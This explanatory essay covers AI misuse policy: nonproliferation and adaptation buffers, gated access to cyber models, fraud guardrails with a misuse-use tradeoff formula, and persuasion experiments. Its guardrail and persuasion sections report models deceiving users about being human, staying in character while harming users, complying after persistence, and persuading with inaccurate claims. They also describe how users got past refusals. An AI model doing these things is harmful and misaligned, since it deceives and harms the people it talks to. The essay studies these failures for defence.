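The controls on chips and weights are capability limits in a strong sense, while most of the safeguards govern use. Hendrycks and colleagues want all of these controls and safeguards because they expect each one to fail sometimes. They don't try to secure the weights against a rival superpower's best spies, because that could take years and American companies would have to let go of many of their foreign researchers.

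It is less clear how long they want the restrictions to last. Critics have assumed they mean indefinitely, and some of their proposals, such as the ban on releasing virology models, have no obvious end date. But the expert version of their paper describes nonproliferation as "not a permanent solution to malicious use". The restrictions would give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. The paper has far more detail on the restrictions than on how to use that time.

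### Why a fixed ability gets harder to contain

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, answered them in a blog post, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that AI could soon make massive attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that existing defences can't reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that the only remedy is to prevent the models from spreading.

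Her main reason is that training the best model in the world gets more expensive every year, while the cost of matching a level of ability falls quickly once a model has reached it. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip in a couple of years.

Policies can have two kinds of target. A *frontier target* concerns whichever models are the most advanced at the time, which governments can track because training them takes so much computing power. A *fixed-capability target* concerns a particular ability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox in a garage. Preventing terrorist attacks is a fixed-capability target, because smallpox is just as dangerous when the model that helped make it is three years behind the best.

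A little arithmetic shows the problem. Suppose that it costs $C$ to train a model with some dangerous ability, that the cost falls by a factor of $f$ every year, and that an attacker can spend $B$. The number of years before the attacker can afford it is

$$t = \frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln f}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a model with a dangerous ability costs 100 million dollars to train today, an attacker has one million, and the cost falls to a third each year. The attacker has to wait about 4.2 years. Chip controls that make everything ten times as expensive for the attacker would add another 2.1 years. A fixed restriction therefore delays the attacker by a fixed amount, and a government that wants to keep the ability contained has to keep tightening the restriction. The wait is shorter if someone publishes a model that has the ability, because the attacker then pays only to run it.

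Toner makes the same point with an analogy to uranium. Suppose people kept finding ways to build a nuclear bomb from less and less uranium. At first, governments could watch the large stocks. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Each year the controls would become more invasive and less effective. Nuclear technology hasn't developed this way, but Toner thinks AI is.

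She doesn't reject the individual measures. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they might well limit who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand. They are therefore more useful for slowing a race between countries than for stopping a terrorist.

This objection is strong against permanent restrictions but weaker against ones that last a few years, some of which Toner supports. She also suspects that many supporters of nonproliferation want only a short delay and are at least as worried about AI escaping human control as about misuse. She thinks they talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable, which makes them appear to want permanent surveillance.

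### Using the delay

Opponents of nonproliferation often show that it would be oppressive and ineffective but go no further, which Toner thinks leaves the original danger unaddressed. She proposes treating the gap between the best models and the widely available ones as an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

For cyberattacks, Toner suggests training the companies that run critical infrastructure, building the best models into defensive software before attackers have anything similar, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. To prepare for biological attacks, governments could have DNA manufacturers screen their orders, develop vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many diseases, stockpile protective equipment and improve the detection of outbreaks. Most of these measures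 are downstream defences that don't need AI. Toner offers the list only as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field.

A buffer can be lengthened from either end.

Companies can delay an ability becoming widely available, for example by keeping new models private for a while, and Toner supports limited restrictions for this purpose. Trials can also help researchers recognise a dangerous ability sooner, and she praises AI companies for measuring how much their models help people with tasks such as making a bioweapon. When she wrote, she thought the results were already clear enough that society had entered the buffer for known pathogens and should start work.

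Toner acknowledges that her plan could fail. The buffer may be too short, or the work too hard, as it could be for the companies that run old power and water systems. Someone may invent a technique that suddenly makes already public models much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is most pessimistic about very fast progress. If several new kinds of attack, economic disruption and international crises all arrived within a few years, along with a risk of losing control of the AI, she thinks our chances would be poor. She still thinks preparation would be a better use of effort than a clampdown. She limits her argument to misuse because people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

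The buffer has turned out to be short, at least for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. A company can fix a lot of software in that time, but it can't replace a water system. If the gap in biology is similar, a universal flu vaccine is unlikely to be developed within it.

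The gap between release dates also doesn't show how much protection a delay provides. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the release of open-weight models, asks anyone who claims that a restriction gains time to name the people it delays, the substitutes they could use, and the protection others will put in place in the meantime. A restriction could help attackers if, for example, a skilled criminal gang found another tool within days while a small hospital waited months for a product it could legally use.

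### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can avoid delaying the wrong people by giving defenders access first. Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon proposed this for cybersecurity in a May 2025 report and called it *differential access*. A developer would promote models with low-risk abilities to everyone who could use them for defence, check who received riskier ones, and give the most dangerous only to a few trusted defenders. They also suggested forming a small group of software and security companies that would use advanced AI to find and fix flaws in their own products.

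Anthropic did something very similar in April 2026 with a new model, Mythos Preview. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws within a few weeks. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave the model only to a small group of organisations that maintain critical software. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying for access, and more than 200 companies and governments had it by early June.

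Some important defenders had to wait for access. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* that the US government's own cyberdefence agency received access only about two months after the launch. CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, warns that government restrictions may also delay the people who need the best models to secure their software.

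Anthropic has since made the model it had withheld broadly available as Fable 5, but with a block on cyber work that could serve either attack or defence, as Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains. The company also began to offer the results of the unrestricted version, Mythos 5, without direct access to it. Customers can have a security product scan their own code and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't ask the underlying model to write an attack. This compromise is promising because it gives defenders much of the benefit without requiring the provider to judge each one's intentions.

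Professionals can apply for capabilities that companies withhold from general users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for vetted security teams, while the company's general models block most cyber work, including some that is harmless. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, which released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August to approved users only. Anthropic also limits the later Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations, partly because of its ability in biology, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

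Restricting access to hacking ability at the level of Claude Mythos 5 gave defenders a head start of about five months. Mythos 5 dated from June 2026, and in November the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models did about equally well in tests on three simulated corporate networks, though neither completed the hardest one. Kimi didn't refuse any of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026).

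In *Beyond Glasswing*, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) doubt that defenders are making good use of the periods when access to a model is restricted. AI is much better at finding flaws than at helping people fix them, and a hasty repair can break the system it was meant to protect. They compare gated access to a Covid lockdown. China kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker and many vulnerable elderly people didn't take them, so a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. Hospitals, ports and water companies could suffer similarly, because they often lack the staff to use a new model even if they are given access. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to decide who needs help first, pay for tools that fit those organisations, and send engineers to install them.

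Proponents of gating also acknowledge its drawbacks. It delays useful products, divides organisations into those with access and those without, and makes it hard for outsiders to check a company's claims about its own model. The company may also end the head start too early. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models the decision as a game and finds that a developer may choose a shorter head start than would be best for society, because it loses money while it waits. This result depends on estimated abilities and assumed costs, so it can't establish the right number of months, but the conflict of interest is plausible.

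### Ordinary fraud and manipulation

None of these positions involves removing the ability to write persuasive or deceptive text, or withholding models that have it from the public, to stop ordinary fraud. Anderljung and Hazell come closest. They would have providers keep advanced language models on their own servers so that the providers can watch for phishing. They also think some specialised tools shouldn't exist at all, such as a model built to strip watermarks from AI-generated images, which would be useful mainly to people with something to hide.

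Hendrycks and colleagues propose restrictions for weapons and attacks on infrastructure, but for false information they prefer to train models to make accurate forecasts, and they warn that heavy-handed censorship can destroy trust. They also reject models that refuse whatever might be harmful or offensive. They do want a rule against AI agents knowingly stating falsehoods, similar to the laws against perjury and fraud. Such a rule would have applied to the dating-app personas that claimed to be human. It wouldn't stop a model from drafting an email for a fraudster who lied about who he was, since the model wouldn't know that anything in the email was false.

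Toner's argument gives little support to limiting models' ability to help with phishing either. A buffer exists only while attackers lack the ability, and freely available models already write convincing scam emails. Many models that would suit a fraudster are also small. *Small models, big threats* (2026) examines the risks from models that need so little computing power that controls on advanced chips would miss them. It notes that a telephone scam script may sound much like an honest telemarketing script, so filters may also fail to distinguish them.

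Temporary limits could make more sense for an ability that fraudsters don't have yet. Ee and Kraprayoon point out that the safety policies of leading AI companies already set thresholds for persuasion as well as for hacking and biology, and they expect buffers to matter in other fields too. Suppose a new model could talk most people into sending money to a stranger. Keeping it private for six months would be worthwhile if banks used the time to introduce a delay on large first payments. A comparable defense against political manipulation is harder to think of, because a government has no fix it could send to every voter before the model became public.

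## Whether guardrails can tell misuse from ordinary use

If models keep the ability to write a convincing email, a provider that wants to stop fraud has to tell fraudulent requests from honest ones. It can do this in four main ways: rules in the system prompt, classifiers on inputs and outputs, reviews of an account's whole history, and identity checks. These differ mostly in the information they use.

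### What each check has to go on

The model has only the conversation to go on when it applies a system-prompt rule, such as a ban on writing in the name of a real company. This makes it hard to tell misuse from ordinary use, because an employee of a timber supplier has every right to write in the supplier's name, and the model can't check who is typing.

An instruction to keep to a human persona also works for whoever writes it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) told three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7) to keep to a human persona, then asked each model five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. None of the 300 answers admitted to being an AI. These models are old now, but the dating-app personas that Anthropic found in April 2026 behaved the same way.

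Developers can train the classifiers that filter inputs and outputs on examples people have labelled harmful or harmless, or they can have a language model do the sorting, as Clifford explains. Many classifiers give text a score, and the provider sets the cut-off for blocking it. A lower cut-off catches more fraud but also blocks more honest requests. When fraudulent and honest text look alike, any cut-off will miss some fraud or block some honest requests.

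Guardrails sometimes block harmless requests because their classifiers are crude. Anderljung and Hazell found that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 wouldn't draw Joe Biden wearing a funny hat while announcing his campaign. A better classifier would allow that picture. Fraud is harder, because potential victims send chatbots the same text that scammers do when they paste in a suspicious message and ask whether it is genuine. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. An input classifier that recognised only the wording of a scam would block these requests. An output classifier should do better, because a warning about a scam is worded differently from the scam itself.

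An account review combines a customer's past requests with details such as where the customer connects from and which other accounts share the same infrastructure. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company gets its leads from detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Investigators then read the activity to work out what the user was doing, try to identify who is behind it, and ban the accounts.

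This takes more time than a filter and intrudes more on privacy, although Clifford notes that a provider can report on broad patterns of misuse without its staff examining individuals' data. Investigators can also review only what the provider has stored, and some business customers use services that retain no data. Anthropic investigated one platform for researchers in countries where the company doesn't offer Claude, but it couldn't see the content of the platform's requests because the platform had used such a service.

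Identity checks use facts about the customer rather than the text. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that providers check their users against lists of known scammers, potential terrorists and organisations under American export restrictions. Checks can also help legitimate customers. A security firm that asks for a sample phishing email to train a client's staff has a good reason, and the provider can confirm that the firm exists.

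An identity check usually does little to show whether someone asking for help with a letter or email plans to commit fraud, because first-time fraudsters have clean records and people in all professions need such help. Identity checks are more useful in biology, because few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous knowledge and most of them work for institutions that a provider can verify. After studying five cases of worrying biological research, Anthropic concluded that classifiers can't reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical areas, and that it should offer the most advanced biological abilities only to trusted users.

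### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Every one of these measures will stop some honest users. Anderljung and Hazell propose a formula for judging whether the protection is worth that cost:

$$\text{Misuse-Use Tradeoff} = \text{Value Ratio} \times \text{Targetedness Ratio}$$

The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total benefit from legitimate use:

$$\text{Value Ratio} = \frac{\text{number of misuses}}{\text{number of uses}} \times \frac{\text{average harm of a misuse}}{\text{average value of a use}}$$

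The Targetedness Ratio measures how well the intervention singles out misuse:

$$\text{Targetedness Ratio} = \frac{\%\text{ true positives}}{\%\text{ false positives}} \times \frac{\text{average effect on misuses}}{\text{average effect on uses}}$$

True positives are misuses that the measure correctly identifies, as a share of all misuses. False positives are legitimate uses that it wrongly identifies, as a share of all legitimate uses. The "average effect" is how much of the harm or value disappears when the measure hits its target. If the whole product is above 1, the measure prevents more harm than the value it destroys. (In their prose, Anderljung and Hazell define the Targetedness Ratio the other way up, as the loss of legitimate value divided by the reduction in harm. The formula is the version to use, since otherwise a more precise filter would get a lower score.)

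Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests to draft a message, and 1,000 of them come from fraudsters. Its filter blocks 50% of the fraudulent requests and 1% of the honest ones. Assume for now that blocking an honest request destroys all its value and blocking a fraudulent one prevents all its harm.

The filter blocks 500 fraudulent requests and about 100,000 honest ones. Its Targetedness Ratio is 50, meaning it is 50 times as likely to block a fraudulent request as an honest one. But there is only about one fraudulent request for every 10,000 honest ones, so the filter is worthwhile only if the average fraudulent request does over 200 times as much harm as the average honest request does good.

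| Policy | Frauds stopped | Honest requests blocked | How many times worse a fraud must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every request | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 9,999 |
| Catch 50%, wrongly block 1% | 500 | 99,990 | about 200 |
| Catch 100%, wrongly block 1% | 1,000 | 99,990 | about 100 |
| Catch 50%, wrongly block 0.01% | 500 | about 1,000 | about 2 |

Catching every fraud would only halve the break-even point. Reducing the wrongly blocked share to 0.01% would divide the break-even point by a hundred, even if the filter still missed half of the frauds. When misuse is rare, a provider therefore gains most from a filter that seldom blocks honest people. Readers learn little from a report that a filter "catches 95% of scams" unless it also gives the rate of false alarms.

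The provider could have people review flagged requests before blocking anything. With the first version of the filter, they would have to read about 100,500 messages to find 500 frauds. At two minutes each, that would take 3,350 hours, and the reviewers often couldn't tell which messages were fraudulent. With the more precise filter, they would read about 1,500 messages, a third of them fraudulent.

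The last part of the formula is the hardest to estimate. An honest user whose request is blocked may reword it and lose a minute. A fraudster may write the message himself or go to another model. If a block removes a tenth of the value of an honest request and prevents a fifth of the harm of a fraudulent one, the break-even point for the first filter falls from 200 to 100. If the block prevents only a hundredth of the harm, the break-even point rises to 2,000.

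Providers rarely learn what a blocked user did next, but OpenAI did in one case. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, which the model refused to do. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without the model's help. The model was right to treat the first request as misuse, but its refusal had little effect on the campaign.

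### Romance scams and three filters

Gressel and colleagues studied romance-baiting scams and reported some of the few public error rates for fraud. In these scams, a stranger builds a friendship or romance with the victim over weeks, then promotes a fake investment. Criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run many of them from guarded compounds, often with trafficked workers.

The researchers interviewed 145 insiders (115 low-level workers and 30 managers, specialists and others) and five victims. In the 34 interviews from late 2024 on, every insider reported using ChatGPT in daily work. They routinely used it to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies, as millions of honest customers do. None of the insiders described a scam that AI ran from beginning to end, and trafficked workers were still cheaper than full automation.

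The researchers ran a seven-day trial with 22 participants to test whether an AI could build the necessary trust. Each participant texted with two partners and believed both were people, although one was an AI agent. On average, participants trusted the AI more. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so when the AI asked, compared with 18% when the human did.

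With so few participants, that gap amounts to about six people. Most of them came from a university community, and the study required them to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas a real target can stop replying. The human partners had six hours of training but lacked a scammer's experience. They also recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool, which some participants may have preferred. The trial is decent evidence that an AI can keep up a friendly deception for a week, but weak evidence that it does so better than a professional.

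The researchers then tested three filters that companies offer to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. For ethical reasons they couldn't send real victims' conversations to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues. Experts on these scams checked 40% of them. For comparison, GPT-4.1 also wrote dialogues for tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chats. The researchers counted a whole conversation as flagged if the filter flagged any message in it.

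| Share of 250 dialogues flagged | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Online shopping scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The researchers read the romance-baiting dialogues that the filters had flagged and found that every flag was a mistake. For example, a filter had classed a fond joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. They therefore reported that the filters detected 0.0% of these dialogues.

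That figure is weaker evidence against the filters than it seems, because the dialogues covered only the early, friendly stages, before anyone asks for money. They contained nothing a filter could reasonably flag, and a filter that did flag them would also flag many real courtships. The OpenAI and Google tools mainly detect abusive language, which explains why they missed the tax scams too. All three tools are products for outside developers, so the results don't show how well the providers' internal systems work.

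The romance results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model lacks the context to recognise misuse. But a classifier can do well when the scam is blatant. The tax scam dialogues used threats and urgent demands, and Llama Guard caught nearly all of them while flagging only one of the 250 ordinary chats.

Those two rates give a Targetedness Ratio of 244 if blocks are as effective against scams as against honest conversations. With one scam for every 10,000 honest conversations, the filter would do more good than harm if a scam did more than about 41 times as much harm as an honest conversation did good. But one false alarm in 250 conversations is too little data to measure a rare error. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01% to 2%, which would put the break-even point anywhere from 1 to over 200. That range includes both the good and the bad filter in the invented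 example. A provider would need to test tens of thousands of ordinary conversations to know which one it had. Those conversations would have to be real, because model-written scams and chats are probably more typical of their kind than the ones people write.

Gressel and colleagues recommend that providers analyse how a conversation develops over days or weeks, for example whether quick intimacy leads to talk of investments. This should work better than checking each message alone. But the insiders said senior staff take over when it is time to get the money, and the researchers expect people to keep doing that part. If so, the provider may have only the friendly part of the conversation on its servers.

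### What account reviews have caught

Even a mediocre filter can be useful if the provider reviews accounts. Suppose a provider uses the filter that flags half of fraudulent requests and 1% of honest ones, but blocks nothing and investigates any account with at least five flags in its first twenty requests. If each flag were independent of the others, this rule would pick out more than 99% of fraudsters and only about one honest user in 700,000.

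Real flags aren't independent, because a debt collector's letters may trigger the filter every day while a careful fraudster's may never trigger it. Still, the calculation explains why Anderljung and Hazell suggest judging users by a series of outputs. It also shows that counting flags is useless if a filter flags none of a scammer's messages, as with the romance dialogues. Investigators then need other evidence.

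Scammers often reveal their intent themselves, because they also use chatbots to run the business. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a fake dating agency, very likely based in Cambodia, that targeted men in Indonesia. Its staff asked ChatGPT to write daily reports on each victim, with an estimate of how much more money they could take from him, and to translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. All of this is very strong evidence of intent, but a filter for scam messages would not look for it.

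OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a second Cambodian network, which kept records of its workers' debts and disciplinary fines. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. A messaging service can receive complaints from the people a scammer contacts, but the company that makes the model usually can't, so each has evidence the other lacks.

In the dating-app case, the connections between accounts were much more useful for detecting misuse than the text of the conversations. The studio reached Claude through resellers in China, and Anthropic says it often catches accounts from such networks by looking for general signs of account abuse. In a few exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the harm to the user came up in the model's reasoning, but the model stayed in character.

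Account reviews have also exposed political operations that a content filter would probably have missed. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian operation that ran a fake think tank in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior. In most cases OpenAI didn't see them make any campaign material with its models, so a filter that looked for propaganda would have found almost nothing. OpenAI had already banned another group of Russian accounts that promoted a think tank in August, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) described a network from China that had covertly joined the American debate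 about new data centres.

Google says it defends Gemini with a similar mixture of classifiers, protections inside the model and the closing of malicious accounts. In February, Google (2026) reported that attackers were using AI to create very realistic phishing scams and that it had disabled accounts associated with malicious activity. By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing a shift among attackers towards using AI on an industrial scale.

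Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). But the company bans people for many reasons, including using Claude from a country where it isn't available, and a single operator can hold thousands of accounts. A separate Anthropic analysis covers 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Neither figure gives a detection rate, because nobody knows how many misusers the company missed.

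All these case studies show that account reviews can find fraud that filters miss, but a company can write only about the operations it found, and it naturally picks the interesting ones. The case studies also don't establish how many honest customers lose their accounts by mistake. They provide a few true positives for applying Anderljung and Hazell's formula to account monitoring, but no percentages. In the wider evidence, Bengio and colleagues likewise find many documented AI scams but little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

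The reports also don't measure how much harm a ban prevents. OpenAI's main evidence about the fake dating agency was what the scammers typed into ChatGPT. Their messages suggested they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this, and scammers who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate. It is also unclear how much the model contributed. OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was a key driver of the scam, and scammers can still buy ads after losing their ChatGPT accounts. In a political operation, some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably because some of the social media accounts that posted them were more popular, and a ChatGPT ban doesn't close those accounts.

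### Users who get past the guardrails or come back

Determined users can get past guardrails. Clifford recalls that people broke through GPT-4's safety training within 24 hours of its release in 2023, although OpenAI had spent six months on safety measures. Providers have improved their defences since then, but Anthropic's 2026 report still includes many failures. In one case, Claude refused a request from a Chinese surveillance operation, then complied when the user persisted. In another, it complied over many sessions and no safeguard stopped it.

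The clearest figures concern an Iranian user who was building tools to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the requests looked like ordinary web development. Refusals and filters therefore seem to work best against people who say openly what they want. Anthropic similarly regards obvious malicious intent in biology requests as a sign that the user isn't very sophisticated.

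Stopping unsophisticated users is still worthwhile, since there are presumably many more of them. Guardrails can also push skilled users towards worse tools. One researcher outside the United States used Claude for work on making bird flu spread between mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on the weakest ones, which Anthropic estimates gave only limited, mostly clerical help. This reduced the risk, but a fraudster loses much less by moving to a weaker model, because even GPT-4 could write a persuasive phishing email.

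Bans have a similar weakness. OpenAI reports that large scam centres very often try to start again after a ban and change some of their habits to avoid detection. The operator of the research platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 returned within days and was using new subscriptions under new identities within weeks. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and of quickly moving its traffic to a second set when Anthropic banned those accounts.

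Stricter identity checks would make it more expensive for banned users to open new accounts. They would deter a small-time fraudster more than an organisation that can buy stolen identities in bulk, and they would inconvenience every honest customer. Companies can also make it harder for scammers to return by sharing information. OpenAI and Meta have exchanged information about scam networks, which helped each of them investigate and remove accounts, so a scammer may have to replace his chatbot account and his WhatsApp groups at the same time.

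A provider's power over a customer ends once the customer no longer needs its model. Anthropic banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, with access to data from about 25 million SIM cards. The ban stopped the design work but didn't affect the platform, which the agency was already running on its own computers with a local model.

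## Whether persuasive power comes from the model, its instructions or personal data

A propagandist or fraudster who loses his account with a leading provider can usually switch to a smaller model that he runs himself. How much persuasive power he loses depends on where that power comes from. If it comes mostly from the model's size, denying him access to the largest models would weaken him. If it comes mostly from the instructions or from facts about the target, the people best placed to stop him are those who supervise the prompts or hold the data.

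Researchers have mostly studied the sources of persuasive power using political opinions, which they can measure before and after a conversation. For fraud, the nearest equivalent test is to send people a harmless phishing email with a link that records who clicks.

### An experiment with 77,000 people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study so far, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, discussed it by text with one of 19 models, and then rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue. The statements covered 707 issues, balanced between left and right. Participants could leave after two turns without losing pay, but they stayed for seven on average, or about nine minutes.

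The researchers measured persuasion as the gap between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group who had no such conversation. The average gap was 9.4 points. GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further in conversation than with a 200-word message. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained.

To study the effect of size, Hackenburg and colleagues compared models by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Each tenfold increase added 1.59 points, with a plausible range of 1.07 to 2.13. Because differences in developers' post-training could hide or exaggerate the effect of size, the researchers also gave a set of open models the same basic chat training. Among these models, each tenfold increase added 1.83 points.

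Among models that their developers had post-trained, the estimated effect of size was only 0.32 points, with a plausible range of -1.18 to 1.85. Differences in post-training were large enough to hide any effect of size in these commercial models. OpenAI's GPT-4o is the clearest example. The August 2024 version moved people 8.62 points and the March 2025 version 11.76, although the two are thought to be the same size. The newer version was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5, which took an estimated five times as much compute. Outsiders can't see what OpenAI changed between the two GPT-4o versions.

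The researchers also varied the instructions. A basic prompt that told the model only to be as persuasive as it could moved people 8.34 points. The best of seven alternatives, which told the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence, moved them 10.60 points, 27% more. Some techniques from psychology did worse than the basic prompt, including appealing to the listener's own moral values and drawing out their views at length before arguing.

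Finally, the researchers trained models to persuade, using two methods. The simpler method trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which made no reliable difference. The other used a *reward model*, a second model that predicts from a conversation how far the person's opinion will move. At every turn, the main model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model selected the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of the open Llama models by 2.32 points. The smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters (weights), rose from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51%.

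The reward model did much less for commercial models, perhaps because their replies resemble one another and leave it little to choose from.

These gains are easier to compare if we convert them into compute. If each tenfold increase adds 1.59 points, then a gain of $g$ points is worth an increase in compute by a factor of

$$10^{\,g/1.59}$$

| Change | Gain in points | Increase in compute with the same effect |
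|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's newer post-training of GPT-4o | 3.50 | about 160 times |
| Reward model, open Llama models | 2.32 | about 29 times |
| Best prompt instead of the basic one | 2.26 | about 26 times |
| Ten times the compute | 1.59 | 10 times |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | about 2.5 times |
| Personal data about the listener | 0.43 | about 1.9 times |

(The GPT-4o figure comes from a direct comparison of the two versions, so it differs slightly from the gap between the scores above.) The last column is a rough estimate. Across the plausible range for compute, the best prompt would match the effect of 12 to 130 times as much training compute. Even at the low end, one paragraph of instructions increased persuasion more than a tenfold increase in training compute would.

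### More facts, and more false ones

Hackenburg and colleagues think the successful methods all get the model to make more factual claims. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. Under the prompt that asked for evidence, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under the others.

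Many of those extra claims were wrong. The researchers had a model with web search check 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% were accurate, but for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the prompt asked for evidence. The newer post-training that made GPT-4o more persuasive also cut the share of accurate claims by about 12.5 percentage points. In the settings the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, models shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who disagreed at the start. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

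The evidence suggests that the models didn't persuade people by misleading them. Once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, conversations with more false ones weren't more persuasive. They also told one large Llama model to make facts up, and it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary evidence prompt. That second test is weak, since the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Still, if falsehoods are a by-product, filtering them out would make the conversations more accurate but not much less persuasive, so a propagandist could still use the model.

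### Newer models and a different best prompt

The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues ended in May 2025. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 19,145 people. The issues were a higher US minimum wage and cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. The researchers counted how many people ended up on the side the model argued for, so their percentages can't be compared directly with movement on a 0 to 100 scale.

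On immigration, a conversation with a model raised that share by 20.3 percentage points on average. A short campaign video raised it by 13.5. (The video lasted a minute at most, so the models also had far more of people's time.)

The models ranked in much the same order in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic's Claude models came first, OpenAI's and Google's were in the middle, and xAI's Grok 4 was usually last. Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. They may be right, since an earlier study by some of the same researchers found an older Claude model no more persuasive than campaign advertising. But each developer's models kept roughly the same rank across two generations, which suggests that post-training matters too. Nobody outside the companies knows the sizes of these models, so the experiments can't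 separate the effects of general ability and post-training.

The prompt that asked for evidence, which Chen and colleagues copied from the earlier study, gave no overall advantage this time. In the second experiment, it appeared to raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's persuasive effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, and it nearly halved GPT-5's, from 20.4 to 11.0. The margins of error on these figures are wide, but GPT-4.1 had shown a similar drop in the first experiment.

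Instructions still matter a lot. Switching between the two prompts changed GPT-5's persuasiveness by more than the gap between the most and least persuasive models in the experiment, so an attacker has reason to try several prompts on whichever model he has. The rule that more evidence means more persuasion no longer holds. In these conversations, citing sources and numbers had no clear association with opinion change, while urging people to act, for example by calling their state representative, had a strong one. That link may not be causal, because a model may well suggest phoning a politician to someone who already seems convinced.

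Chatbots probably wouldn't refuse him often. Every chatbot in the first experiment carried out the persuasion task. In the second, Claude declined once and discussed both sides instead.

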